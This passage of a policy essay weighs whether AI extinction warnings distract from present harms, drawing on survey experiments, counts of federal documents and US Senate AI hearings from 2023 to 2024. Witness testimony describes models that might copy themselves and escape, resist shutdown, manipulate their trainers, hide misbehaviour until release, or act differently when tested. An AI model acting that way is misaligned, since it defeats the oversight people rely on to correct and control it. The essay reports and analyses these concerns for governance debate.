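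Choosing a law requires a different kind of evidence, about what a particular measure would cost, whom it would bind and whether it would work. The capture argument and the fear of emergency powers apply mostly to this choice, as does the complaint about unreliable probabilities, which concerns the use of a number to justify a restriction. A committee could accept all three objections and still hear the testimony, but even accepting the testimony in full could leave it no closer to choosing between a halt, a licence, a liability rule and a research budget. For example, proof that the risk was 10% would settle the value of p in the calculation but leave r as uncertain as before.

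## Do warnings of catastrophe reduce attention to present harms?

Critics of extinction warnings think the warnings draw attention throughout politics and research away from people whom AI already harms. For example, a committee that spends a morning on loss of control cannot spend that time on fraud or biased hiring software. Part of this distraction argument is a claim about cause and effect, so evidence can count for or against it.

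### How its proponents put it

On 28 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Its signatories asked whether people should "risk loss of control of our civilization", according to the text in Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023). Three days later the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR, 2023) published a reply from Margaret Mitchell and her co-authors on "Stochastic Parrots", a well-known 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. They called it "dangerous to distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse". They complained that the letter addressed none of the harms already under way, such as the exploitation of workers, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power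 among a few people. Mitchell said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have".

That June, the Nature editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argued that such talk does damage in two ways. First, the image of an all-powerful machine drives nations to race for it, which brings investment to technology firms and weakens the case for regulating them. Second, the talk lets a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation. In Scientific American in 2023, Hanna and Bender accused company laboratories of publishing reports that "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios".

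Put together, these texts support an argument along the following lines:

1. The public, legislators and funders have limited attention, time and money for AI.
2. Warnings of extinction take some of these away from present harms.
3. Present harms are documented, while extinction is speculative.

Conclusion: the warnings leave present harms with less attention than they deserve.

Hardly anyone disputes the first premise, that attention is limited. Noema's 2023 essay *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* states it explicitly and adds that people take cues from one another about what to attend to. But limited attention does not imply the second premise, that attention to extinction comes at the expense of AI's present harms. That attention could come from subjects unrelated to AI. Worry about one danger of a technology could also make people more alert to its others, as *Worries about AI are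 usually complements not substitutes* argues.

The words "than they deserve" depend on the third premise. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% could accept that warnings take time from other subjects, and approve. So two legislators may agree on how many hearings each subject got and still disagree about whether the warnings were a distraction. Not every critic wants the subject dropped. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, take long-term risks seriously but think that extreme positions about superintelligence undermine good governance.

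The second premise also combines several effects that can occur separately. The public may worry less about present harms. Committees may hold fewer hearings on them, and funders may pay for less research. Or committees may call computer scientists and executives instead of the people DAIR wanted them to hear, such as gig workers, artists whose work companies had taken, and the content moderators who filter a system's worst outputs. A survey can test the effect on public worry, but testing the others requires checking hearing calendars, research budgets and witness lists.

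### Testing the effect on public concern

The best evidence on the public comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total: 3,000 Americans recruited in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to select favorable results afterwards.

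Each participant belonged to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with their opening lines. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another about its immediate harms, and the third about its benefits. The control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the topic would differ between groups, not the style.

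Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first experiment, they rated AI's "capability", meaning how likely they thought AI was to cause a problem or be able to cause one. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question combined probability and severity, so in the second they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened. The third experiment used all three measures.

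The table gives the estimated effect of reading the existential-risk headlines. The P value indicates how likely a difference at least that large would be by chance alone. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it because they tested many hypotheses. By convention, a value below 0.05 counts as significant.

| What participants rated | Experiment and scale | Change in rating | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First, 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
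| | Third, 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First, 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second, 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines strengthened people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not make people think AI was less capable of causing harm now, and in the first experiment they made people think it was more capable. In the third experiment, participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, and that AI was more capable of causing them, whatever they had read. They rated the impact of both kinds of harm about equally.

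In the second experiment, however, people who had read about extinction thought present harms would matter less, by 0.42 points out of ten, though the adjusted P value just missed the usual cut-off for significance. The third experiment, which had more participants, did not find this difference. But it recruited only Americans, while half of the earlier sample was British, so it does not rule out an effect in Britain. Still, one borderline result among this many is weak support for the distraction argument.

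Campaigners who have studied their own messages also doubt that talk of extinction dominates public concern. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), some of whom work for campaign groups, argue that such talk has not produced lasting mobilisation. They find that concern rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. If they are right, warnings of extinction compete poorly for public attention, and campaigners who want to mobilise people have reason to talk about these issues.

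### From public opinion to a committee's calendar

Someone filling in a rating scale can give both extinction and discrimination nine out of ten, but a committee chair with six free dates before the summer has to choose among topics. Hoes and Gilardi asked for rankings in their earlier experiments, which force more of a choice, but their published test of distraction uses ratings. They also measured the response to five headlines, not to years of coverage. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes drew a suitably modest conclusion, that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

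Public worry is also only one influence on a legislature. ControlAI briefs lawmakers in person, and companies employ lobbyists, so a warning can change an agenda even if the public ignores it. Nature's two mechanisms, rivalry between nations and the prominence of executives, could likewise affect legislation even if every voter still ranked bias above extinction.

The experiments do not refute an earlier complaint about agendas from researchers at the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Durham. In *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024) describe a "visibility gap" between documented consequences and speculative risks. They argue that the British government's AI Safety Summit of November 2023 and the G7's Hiroshima process concentrated on technical safety and catastrophe and drew attention away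 from urgent social problems. To show what was missing, they reviewed 167 papers and sorted the harms in them into 14 categories.

The review shows a large literature on present harms, but it is less useful for measuring the gap because it counts research papers, not the contents of governance texts. The critics' best evidence of the gap may be the summit's programme, in which three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk and one with democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers argued that existing international processes and national policies were better places to deal with the other harms. That is a reasonable division of labour, provided that governments do address those harms there.

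Swoboda and colleagues think that they largely do. Their philosophical analysis breaks the distraction argument into four supposed effects of extinction talk: more hype and investment, policy debates that executives dominate while advocating self-regulation, companies that steer discussion towards the future, and politicians who write proposals for AI that does not yet exist. For each one they ask whether it is happening, whether extinction talk causes it, and whether it would take attention from present harms. They point out, for example, that executives have long dominated policy debates about tobacco and energy, usually by playing risks down, so wealth and power explain their prominence better. They conclude that the argument is "largely unsupported", though they accept that some distraction is possible. (Uuk's employer published the pause letter.)

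Some of their evidence comes from indicators that Grunewald, who works in AI governance and leans towards the side worried about extinction, compiled in late 2023:

- Policy: President Biden's executive order on AI that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement. Between June and November, members of Congress introduced bipartisan bills on subjects including workers' rights, election interference and deepfakes.
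- Searches: Google searches for algorithmic bias and AI ethics rose after extinction reached the news. In a statistical model, a rise of one standard deviation in searches for existential risk went with a fall of 0.3 standard deviations for copyright and a rise of 0.3 for the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased AI. For most topics the effect was indistinguishable from zero.
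- Followers: Critics who concentrate on present harms gained followers on Twitter at least as fast as before.
- Money: In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, after $570,000 over five years in 2021. DAIR received $1.1 million over two years, after $1 million over three. That November, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms.
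- Environmental politics: Rich countries went on reducing air pollution while they worried about climate change, although that does not prove that the worry cost nothing.

Grunewald admits that each indicator is weak. The search model leaves out other influences, and a foundation may have settled its August grants before the pause letter appeared. Private grants also do not measure public research budgets. All of these figures show attention to present harms holding steady or growing, but ChatGPT was raising interest in AI generally at the time, and that attention might have grown faster without the warnings. Still, the most pessimistic version of the argument, that the warnings push present harms off the agenda, does not fit what happened in 2023.

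A more recent review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026), discusses the visibility gap alongside the Zurich experiments. It treats the effects on agendas, funding and expertise as open questions.

### Counting documents by subject

A count of what legislatures and agencies write about would test the claim more directly. Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, examined 684 federal documents from January 2020 to 20 January 2026, including bills, laws, regulations and executive orders. They recorded which of 24 risks each document mentioned and whether it set out detailed measures against them. A document could mention several risks. These are some of their counts, with percentages calculated from them:

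| Risk | Documents that mention it | With detailed measures |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 160 (23%) | 62 |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | 130 (19%) | 50 |
| AI that possesses dangerous capabilities | 123 (18%) | 40 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 (16%) | 48 |
| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 87 (13%) | 37 |
| AI that pursues its own goals against human goals or values | 38 (6%) | 10 |
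| Inequality and declining job quality | 36 (5%) | 7 |

AI with its own goals, the category closest to loss of control, appears in about one document in eighteen, and only ten documents do much about it. Fraud appears four times as often. A critic could answer that dangerous capabilities and mass harm are also catastrophic risks, and that each appears more often than discrimination. That is fair, though many people who worry about weapons or cyberattacks do not expect anyone to lose control of AI.

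The complaint that present harms are neglected is strongest for jobs. But Hung and colleagues suggest that questions of distribution get little coverage because the parties find it hard to agree on them, an explanation that doesn't depend on warnings of extinction.

The figures are a limited test of the distraction argument. An AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, classified the documents after the researchers compared several models with human reviewers on six documents. Proposals count the same as laws. General statutes, including those that already forbid fraud and discrimination, are mostly absent, so the count understates the protection people have against present harms. Most importantly, the count combines six years, so it can't show whether there was a change after spring 2023, as there should be if the distraction argument is right.

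A fair test of whether warnings of catastrophe reduce attention to present harms would track both the number and the share of hearings on each subject over several years. Suppose a committee holds six hearings on AI one year, all about present harms. If it holds ten the next year, four of them about extinction, the share about present harms falls from 100% to 60%, but the number stays at six. If it instead holds six again and gives four to extinction, only two are about present harms. Nobody seems to have published a count of hearings by subject, though researchers have studied who testified in the Senate and a House of Lords committee has ranked the two kinds of risk.

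*Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) found that 31 American states had set up committees to study AI and 18 had published reports, nearly all of them since 2023. Discrimination or toxic content came up in 61% of the reports and misinformation in 44%. The paper also scored each report from zero to two on how thoroughly it discussed benefits and risks in each area of life, for a maximum of 36 points across the 18 states. For government services, benefits scored 30 and risks 21. For agriculture, the reports mentioned benefits but no risks.

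Eleven of the 18 committees gave economic growth as a reason for their work. If anything competed with present harms for space in these reports, it was probably the hope of growth. That hope is left out when the debate is described, as it usually is, as a contest between people worried about present harms and people worried about catastrophe. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) describes three rival groups, including the accelerationists, who present AI as a transformative force that society should unleash.

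### Laws that serve both concerns

Competition for attention does less damage if both sides want the same law. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, a 2023 article in *Time*, Brauner and Chan argue that work on AI's current problems could also help prevent extinction. Bender, Gebru, McMillan-Major and Mitchell, who wrote "Stochastic Parrots", agreed with some of the pause letter, including its calls to label synthetic media and not to leave decisions about AI to "unelected tech leaders".

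Incident reporting is probably the easiest case. A law might require companies to tell an agency when an AI system causes serious harm or gets past its controls. The same agency could take a report about a chatbot that encouraged a teenager to hurt herself and one about agents like those that broke into Hugging Face. But what the law covers depends on how it defines an incident. A definition that requires mass deaths would exclude the teenager's case, and even one that requires only an injured person would exclude an escape that harmed nobody, which may be the most useful warning about loss of control anyone gets.

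Any outside audit needs independent people with access to a company's models and records. DAIR wanted companies to document and disclose their training data and the design of their models, and an auditor worried about loss of control would ask for much the same documents. But an auditor looking for present harms would compare error rates for black and white applicants, while one worried about loss of control would check whether the model behaves differently when it can tell it is being tested. On a fixed budget, these tests still compete for money, so someone has to decide how many of each to run.

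Liability makes developers pay for damage that their systems cause, and it comes close to DAIR's demand that builders answer for what their products generate. A company that expects to pay for fraud and break-ins has a reason to prevent both. No court would be left to hear a case after human extinction, so liability protects against extinction only by making companies more careful about smaller accidents. Even in a catastrophe that people survived, the damages could far exceed the company's assets.

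### Laws that serve only one

A limit on training, by contrast, does not address harms from existing systems. The pause letter would have stopped work on systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, but left GPT-4 and every weaker system in use. A job applicant rejected by biased software in March 2023 would have gained nothing from the pause. People who fear loss of control value such a limit because it takes effect before the dangerous system exists.

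Bans on particular uses have the opposite gap. A legislature can ban police from using face recognition, or ban anyone from making sexual images of a real person without consent. These bans protect identifiable people immediately, but they don't stop a laboratory from training a much more capable model.

A legislature can pass a training limit and a ban on certain uses in the same session, but the two bills compete for sponsors, drafters and votes. A member who has backed one AI bill may also feel that the subject is dealt with. Swoboda and colleagues concede a similar trade-off in technical work. Someone concerned with present harms might prioritize cleaning bias and abuse out of training data, but on some accounts of existential risk this would achieve nothing.

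## The United States Senate, 2023 to 2024

Between May 2023 and September 2024, the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law held six hearings titled "Oversight of AI". Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, chaired them, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was the senior Republican. Both are former state attorneys general who thought Congress had waited far too long to regulate social media.

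| Date | Subject | Witnesses |
|---|---|---|
| 16 May 2023 | Rules for AI | Sam Altman (OpenAI), Gary Marcus (New York University), Christina Montgomery (IBM) |
| 25 July 2023 | Principles for regulation | Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Yoshua Bengio (University of Montreal), Stuart Russell (Berkeley) |
| 12 September 2023 | Legislating on AI | William Dally (Nvidia), Brad Smith (Microsoft), Woodrow Hartzog (Boston University) |
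| 10 January 2024 | The future of journalism | Two heads of media trade associations, a magazine publisher, a journalism professor |
| 16 April 2024 | Election deepfakes | New Hampshire's secretary of state, three heads of AI start-ups |
| 17 September 2024 | Insiders' perspectives | Helen Toner and William Saunders (both formerly OpenAI), Margaret Mitchell (formerly Google), David Evan Harris (formerly Meta) |

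The hearings on journalism and election deepfakes dealt with present harms. Witnesses discussed loss-of-control arguments at length in July 2023, and the subject came up again in September 2024, this time with a critic of those arguments on the panel.

### Altman asks for a licence

Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified in May 2023, less than six months after the company released ChatGPT. Blumenthal read out Altman's earlier warning that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival, then suggested that he might have been thinking of jobs. Altman's answer was about jobs. Marcus, another witness, told the senators that unemployment was not Altman's worst fear and that Altman should say what was. Altman then said that the industry could "cause significant harm to the world" and that this might happen in many ways, but he named none of them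 in that answer. The exchange is in the official transcript, the U.S. Senate's *Oversight of A.I.*

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, gave him another opening. He asked the witnesses to assume that somebody in the AI world might, deliberately or not, use the technology to kill everyone, and to name two or three reforms. Altman proposed three:

1. A new agency would license any AI development above a certain level of capability, and could take the licence away.
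2. The agency would set safety standards and test models for dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves and escaping onto other computers.
3. Independent experts would audit whether a model met the standards.

Loss of control entered the record as an item in a proposed safety test. Altman did not explain why a model might try to escape or how likely that was, and the senators discussed his remedy far more than the danger meant to justify it.

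Altman also said that the oversight should concentrate on the few companies able to train the largest models, including his own, according to GeekWire's *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls for incredible scrutiny of major AI tech companies* (2023). He added that new law should not stop smaller companies and open-source developers. That partly answers the charge of regulatory capture, though the effect would depend on where the agency set the threshold.

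Marcus wanted a review before wide release, like the Food and Drug Administration's review of medicines, and an agency that could recall a product. Montgomery disagreed with both men and asked for "precision regulation". According to SecurityWeek, she explained this as rules for particular uses of AI instead of for the technology itself. Such rules cover biased hiring software well but would not apply to a laboratory that loses control of a model before anyone has put it to use.

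The senators were delighted that an executive was asking for regulation. Dick Durbin, who chaired the full Judiciary Committee, could not recall a large company pleading for it before. Kennedy asked Altman whether he would be qualified to run a new agency to regulate AI, and Altman replied that he loved his current job. A memo by the law firm Akin Gump (2023) records members calling for a federal agency. Hawley was less enthusiastic because he expected the industry to capture any such agency, and he preferred to let injured people sue. Blumenthal warned that companies would easily outmaneuver an agency that lacked money and scientists.

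Outside groups could add to the record in writing. The Future of Life Institute, which had published the pause letter that March, sent a memorandum that begins on page 1,459.

### Three witnesses and no sceptic

In July 2023 the subcommittee invited three witnesses who all took loss of control seriously, and none who would dispute that concern. After reading their written statements, Blumenthal told them that his constituents kept calling AI "scary" and that the testimony reinforced the nightmares, according to the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024). He meant this as praise, and described their views as objective and based on facts.

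Russell, who made the central argument, said that most of his work over the previous decade had been on how people could keep power forever over entities more powerful than themselves. He described the difficulty that begins when engineers give a system a fixed objective that leaves out something people care about. He called this the King Midas problem, after the king who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. In his example, social media companies trained algorithms to maximise clicks, and the algorithms learned to do it by manipulating users and polarising societies. He added that developers don't even know what objectives large language models have, because the models imitate people and probably absorb human goals in doing so.

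Russell weakened his own social media example later that afternoon. When Senator Amy Klobuchar asked about researchers' access to platform data, he said he had negotiated with one large platform for three years before it backed out. He said the companies had the data that would reveal their algorithms' effects, but researchers did not. If so, senators could not independently confirm his main real-world example.

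Bengio's case was mostly about timing. ChatGPT had surprised him and many colleagues, and they had revised their estimates of when machines might reach human-level intelligence from decades or centuries to "a few years or decades". He worried most about the short end of that range, say five years, because it would leave too little time to prepare. He said a system might do severe harm because somebody told it to, or because it developed strategies at odds with human values. He named four things governments could act on: who has access to powerful systems, whether the systems act as intended, how capable they are, and how much they can do in the world.

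Bengio also said that, by his calculations, good regulation might make a rogue AI a hundred times less likely to appear. Nobody on the subcommittee asked to see those calculations, though it would have been a fair request. In the earlier break-even calculation, his claim corresponds to an r of 99%, but for a whole regime of regulation rather than a single measure.

Amodei grouped the risks by how soon they would arise. Bias, privacy and misinformation were already problems, misuse of AI for science and engineering would come next, and autonomous models might threaten humanity later. He used his few minutes to discuss the second group. Anthropic had spent six months working with biosecurity experts to study whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon. Existing tools could supply some of the missing steps, though incompletely and unreliably, and a "straightforward extrapolation"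 suggested that AI could supply them all within two or three years.

This was the only new experimental work anyone described that day, and it concerned how a murderer could use an obedient system. Amodei was much vaguer about loss of control. He said truly autonomous models were more than two or three years away, but perhaps not a lot more, and he later placed the risk of models copying themselves "some unspecified period" after the biological risk. When Blumenthal asked about AutoGPT, a tool that turned a chatbot into a simple agent, Amodei said such systems were not particularly effective yet and worried him mainly as a sign of where the technology was going.

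All three wanted outside testing. Russell also wanted a "kill switch" that operators would have to use if a system broke into other computers or copied itself, and compulsory recall of products that violated the rules. He argued that no government could match the roughly $10 billion a month then going into AGI start-ups, but that a company facing recall would spend its own money on understanding its systems. Bengio proposed several secure laboratories, jointly overseen by allied countries, to develop defences against rogue AI. He wanted more than one country involved in case one stopped being a democracy.

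Bengio and Russell had signed the pause letter four months earlier, but neither asked for a pause at the hearing. Blumenthal raised the idea but said he didn't think it would happen, because companies were in a gold rush.

### What the senators asked about

Blumenthal's first question in July was about the 2024 election. Klobuchar then raised fake campaign videos and callers who imitate a grandchild's voice to get money. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee asked about privacy and musicians' pay, and complained that Spotify had given a country singer 13 rounds of suggestions before including a song by a woman. Hawley questioned Amodei about Google's stake in Anthropic, then asked about Taiwan's chip factories and Kenyan workers who had been paid less than $4 an hour to screen violent material for ChatGPT. Hawley's dystopia was a world where two or three corporations controlled AI.

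On this evidence, the warnings did not displace discussion of present harms, even at the hearing where they were strongest. If anything, three specialists in the control of advanced AI spent much of their time on subjects that other witnesses knew better. Russell said that others knew more about copyright than he did, and recommended a colleague.

Blumenthal raised loss of control in his second round of questions. He told the witnesses he thought they all agreed that superhuman AI was not decades away but "perhaps just a couple of years away". In fact, Bengio had allowed for decades, and Amodei's estimate of two to three years was for biological weapons, a separate danger that Blumenthal had conflated with superhuman AI. Bengio immediately corrected him, saying that it might take a few years or a couple of decades because research is impossible to predict.

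Blumenthal wanted a regulator that would also fund research into countermeasures, for example against a system that resists being turned off. He asked whether the law should require "safety brakes", Microsoft's term for a way to shut a system down. Amodei agreed, because tests would at some point pass a model that later proved dangerous. Blumenthal then pointed out that AI companies had no obligation to report alarming incidents to anyone, and all three witnesses nodded when he proposed making such reports compulsory.

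### An outline for a law

Blumenthal and Hawley published their *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* in early September 2023. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists its five parts as a licensing regime under an independent body, legal accountability for harms, national security, transparency, and protection for consumers and children. Companies would have to register sophisticated general-purpose models and models for high-risk uses. The oversight body could audit the companies, and people could sue over breaches of privacy or civil rights, according to Crowell's *Oversight of AI*. Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023) reports that Blumenthal called the framework the first tough, comprehensive blueprint for enforceable AI protections and hoped to have a detailed proposal by the end of the year.

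Much of this matches what witnesses had asked for. A licence that required testing before release could address loss of control if the tests covered it. But the framework did not mention loss of control by name, and it used "safety brakes" differently. In July the phrase had meant stopping a model that was spreading like a virus. The framework put it under consumer protection, where it included telling people that an AI system was making a decision about them and letting them ask for human review.

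Days later the subcommittee heard testimony on the plan. Brad Smith of Microsoft welcomed it. Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor, warned that transparency and ethical principles were half measures unless the law also banned some uses outright. William Dally, chief scientist of Nvidia, called uncontrollable general intelligence science fiction and said that people would always decide how much power to give to machines. The hearings therefore included a flat denial of the loss-of-control argument, but it came from an executive whose company sold AI chips, and it came seven weeks after Russell and Bengio testified, so senators could not put one side's argument to the other.

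### Behind closed doors

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, thought ordinary hearings were too slow for the subject. With two Republicans and another Democrat, he organised nine "AI Insight Forums" between September and December 2023, each with a dozen or more guests. Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Bill Gates attended the first. Hawley stayed away and called the event a cocktail party for the big technology companies. The public could not watch the forums, but Schumer's office published written statements from the guests.

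The eighth forum, on 6 December, was titled "Risk, Alignment, and Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". Its guests included Russell, Malo Bourgon of MIRI, and researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic. Also present were Andrew Ng, a leading AI researcher who has long dismissed fears of extinction, the venture capitalist Martin Casado, and Janet Haven of Data & Society, a research institute that studies technology's present effects on people. This panel was much better suited to testing the argument than July's, since believers, sceptics and critics could answer each other directly. However, the forum has no public transcript, so nobody outside the room can check which claims withstood criticism.

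Schumer's group published its conclusions in May 2024 as *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*, a "roadmap" for the Senate's committees. Its best-known recommendation was to raise federal spending on non-military AI research to at least $32 billion a year. On AGI, it noted that experts did not agree on a definition or on when anyone might build it. It encouraged committees to define the term, estimate the likelihood and the size of the risks, and then develop a policy. It did not propose a licensing agency or a limit on training.

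Asking for a better estimate is a defensible response to contested evidence, but the roadmap set no deadline and assigned the task to no particular body, and the Senate had no technical office that could take it on. People worried about present harms also criticized the roadmap. In a "shadow report", a coalition of civil-society groups accused the senators of listening mainly to industry and offering little on discrimination, workers or the environment.

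### Former insiders and a critic

The last hearing, in September 2024, covered both concerns. Toner told the subcommittee that outsiders treat human-level AI as science fiction or marketing, whereas many people inside the leading companies expect to build it within 10 or 20 years, and some within one to three. She said many of them also thought that success could lead to "literal human extinction". She presented this as a fact about the companies, and said she did not know how soon human-level AI would arrive or how hard it would be to control. When Hawley asked whether OpenAI was doing enough for safety, she replied that it depended on how fast its research advanced. She had serious concerns if the company's boldest forecasts were right, and somewhat fewer if they were not.

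Saunders had spent three years at OpenAI working on techniques for understanding and controlling AI systems. He explained that trainers reward a model when it appears to do the right thing, and that a more capable model might learn to manipulate them or hide misbehaviour until its release. The team responsible for this problem no longer existed, and its leaders had resigned after struggling to get resources. According to the Tech Policy Press transcript, he also said that weak security had for long periods left hundreds of employees able to steal the company's most advanced systems, including GPT-4. Hearings are good for this sort of specific claim from a former employee, which investigators could check.

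His evidence about capability was weaker. He said that OpenAI's new model, o1, had gone from failing to qualify for a prestigious computing contest to winning a gold medal. According to OpenAI's announcement, a specially trained version of the model did about as well as the median competitor under the contest's limit of 50 attempts per problem, and reached the gold-medal threshold only when the company allowed 10,000. No senator raised the discrepancy, and few could have been expected to notice it.

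Near the end of the hearing, Blumenthal asked when AI would be as smart as people. Saunders put the chance of "something that could be catastrophically dangerous" within about three years at 10% or more. He was estimating the chance that a dangerous system would exist, which is higher than the chance that one would cause a catastrophe.

Mitchell, who co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots", declined to make a prediction. She said she knew what it meant for a machine to do well on particular tasks, but not what it meant for one to have human-level intelligence. She suspected that pursuing AGI was a mistake and suggested building models for specific jobs, which people could test and control more easily. This criticism of the companies' goal would appeal to many people who fear losing control. Most of her testimony concerned data. She said developers have nothing like a recipe that relates what goes into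 a model to what comes out. She also agreed with Saunders that safety staff had too little influence and that employees needed protection when they reported problems.

Harris described attending Russell's conferences with hundreds of computer scientists who had devoted their careers to preventing AI from wiping out humanity. As a sociologist who worked on bias, elections and harm to children, he found it hard to decide whether they were right. But he found almost no disagreement on policy, because everyone wanted liability, licensing, registration and labels for AI-generated content. His account is a counterexample to the idea that people worried about extinction must compete with people worried about harms like bias, though he skipped the details. Labeling a fake video doesn't help a laboratory control its model, and a licensing body would still have to decide what to test for.

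Blumenthal took up the point, saying that the date of human-level AI was not so important because the abuses were already happening and Congress should act at once. He called deepfakes and fraud "a preview" of worse to come. This let him support action on both current abuses and later dangers, and it probably helped keep Hawley's support. It also meant that the subcommittee never had to decide whether the loss-of-control argument was sound.

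Other members admitted that they had trouble understanding the subject. Durbin called himself a "liberal arts lawyer" and asked how a government could regulate an industry it didn't understand. Mitchell thought it could hire the necessary people, but pointed out that large companies were offering pay packages worth a million dollars. Kennedy told the witnesses that the American people didn't understand them, and that often he didn't either. Blackburn came closest to the technical issue when she asked whether a system that can act poses a different danger from one that can only think. Toner answered that the ability to act was neither the same as intelligence nor separate from it. She said companies could already turn chatbots into basic agents with a little extra software, and that as far as she knew, all the top companies were working on it.

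### Leach's reading of the series

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied all six hearings, some 15 hours of testimony. She first classified the witnesses by the interests they represented. Then she sorted passages of one to six lines into themes, writing memos as she went on what the participants seemed to take for granted about AI. She found three understandings that industry witnesses put forward and senators took up:

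- AI will bring enormous benefits. Witnesses promised help with cancer and climate change, and Russell valued human-level AI at $14 quadrillion or more. Leach argues that such promises make any present harm look worth bearing.
- AI is inevitable. Dally said that the genie was out of the bottle, and Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Leach includes Blumenthal's dismissal of a pause.
- AI serves the nation. Leach calls this "AI nationalism", the belief that American companies spread American values and that heavy regulation would be foreign or would help China.

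Her standpoint is openly critical. She draws on critics such as Emily Bender, describes AI as dependent on extracting data, labour and energy, and set out to trace the industry's influence. Another reader of the same transcripts might have chosen different themes. She does not report how often each theme occurred or whether a second person checked her coding, so the study shows that these ideas were present but not how dominant they were. It also cannot show that senators got them from the witnesses.

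The paper says that the participants "overwhelmingly" represented the technology industry, but its counts are inconsistent. It gives 21 people testifying in one place and ten industry representatives among sixteen participants in another. Its appendix lists 21 people. Leach classes eight of them as purely from the technology industry, three as partly so and two as formerly so. She classes Harris as an academic formerly in civil society, although he told the subcommittee that he had spent five years at Facebook and Meta.

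| Who counts as industry | Witnesses out of 21 |
|---|---|
| Technology industry only | 8 (38%) |
| Plus those with a partial tie | 11 (52%) |
| Plus Toner and Saunders, formerly in the industry | 13 (62%) |
| Plus Harris | 14 (67%) |

The larger totals include Marcus, Mitchell and Saunders, who came to criticise the companies. Eight is the fairest count of people speaking for the industry, which is still a lot given that corporations supplied just under 9% of witnesses in the congressional hearing records that Ban and colleagues compiled. The Senate list includes no trade unionist and no private citizen whom an AI system had harmed.

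Leach also argues that senators dropped the witnesses' caveats. Altman had said that current systems could not yet cure cancer or solve climate change, while Blumenthal spoke in July of "enormously productive uses" such as curing cancer. But in the official transcript, Blumenthal goes on in the same sentence to call these uses "potentially productive", which Leach's quotation leaves out. Durbin, her other example, also spoke of AI's "potential".

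Her general point still holds. The best evidence for it is Blumenthal's remark that superhuman AI might be a couple of years away, which she cites for a different purpose, to ask why he would not consider slowing development. Bengio's estimate was "few years or decades", so Blumenthal dropped a qualification, this time about danger rather than benefit. He did something similar in September 2024, when he said that AI as smart as people was no longer far off and gave one to three years as the latest prediction. That was only the shortest of the insiders' estimates in Toner's testimony.

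Leach is also too hard on Blumenthal when she says he and Altman would not consider regulation to slow AI or limit the companies' power. Both men proposed an agency that could refuse or withdraw licences, and such an agency can slow AI and limit the companies' power.

### What came of the hearings

Blumenthal had hoped for a detailed proposal by the end of 2023, but none appeared. At the September 2024 hearing he said that the text would be available "very, very shortly". AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, lists the framework as proposed but not enacted. The Congress ended in January 2025 without a bill to put the framework into effect, and the two senators later turned to a narrower bill.

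Bills about present harms also stalled, so the lack of legislation can't be blamed on the nature of the warnings. Klobuchar told the last hearing that her two bills on AI in elections had cleared committee but that Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader, was holding them up. In June 2023, Blumenthal and Hawley had introduced a short bill to deny AI companies the legal immunity that protects social media, and Senator Ted Cruz blocked Hawley's attempt to pass it without a vote. The Kids Online Safety Act, mostly about social media, had a text that members could vote on, and parents had campaigned for it for years. It passed the Senate by 91 votes to three in 2024 but died in the House.

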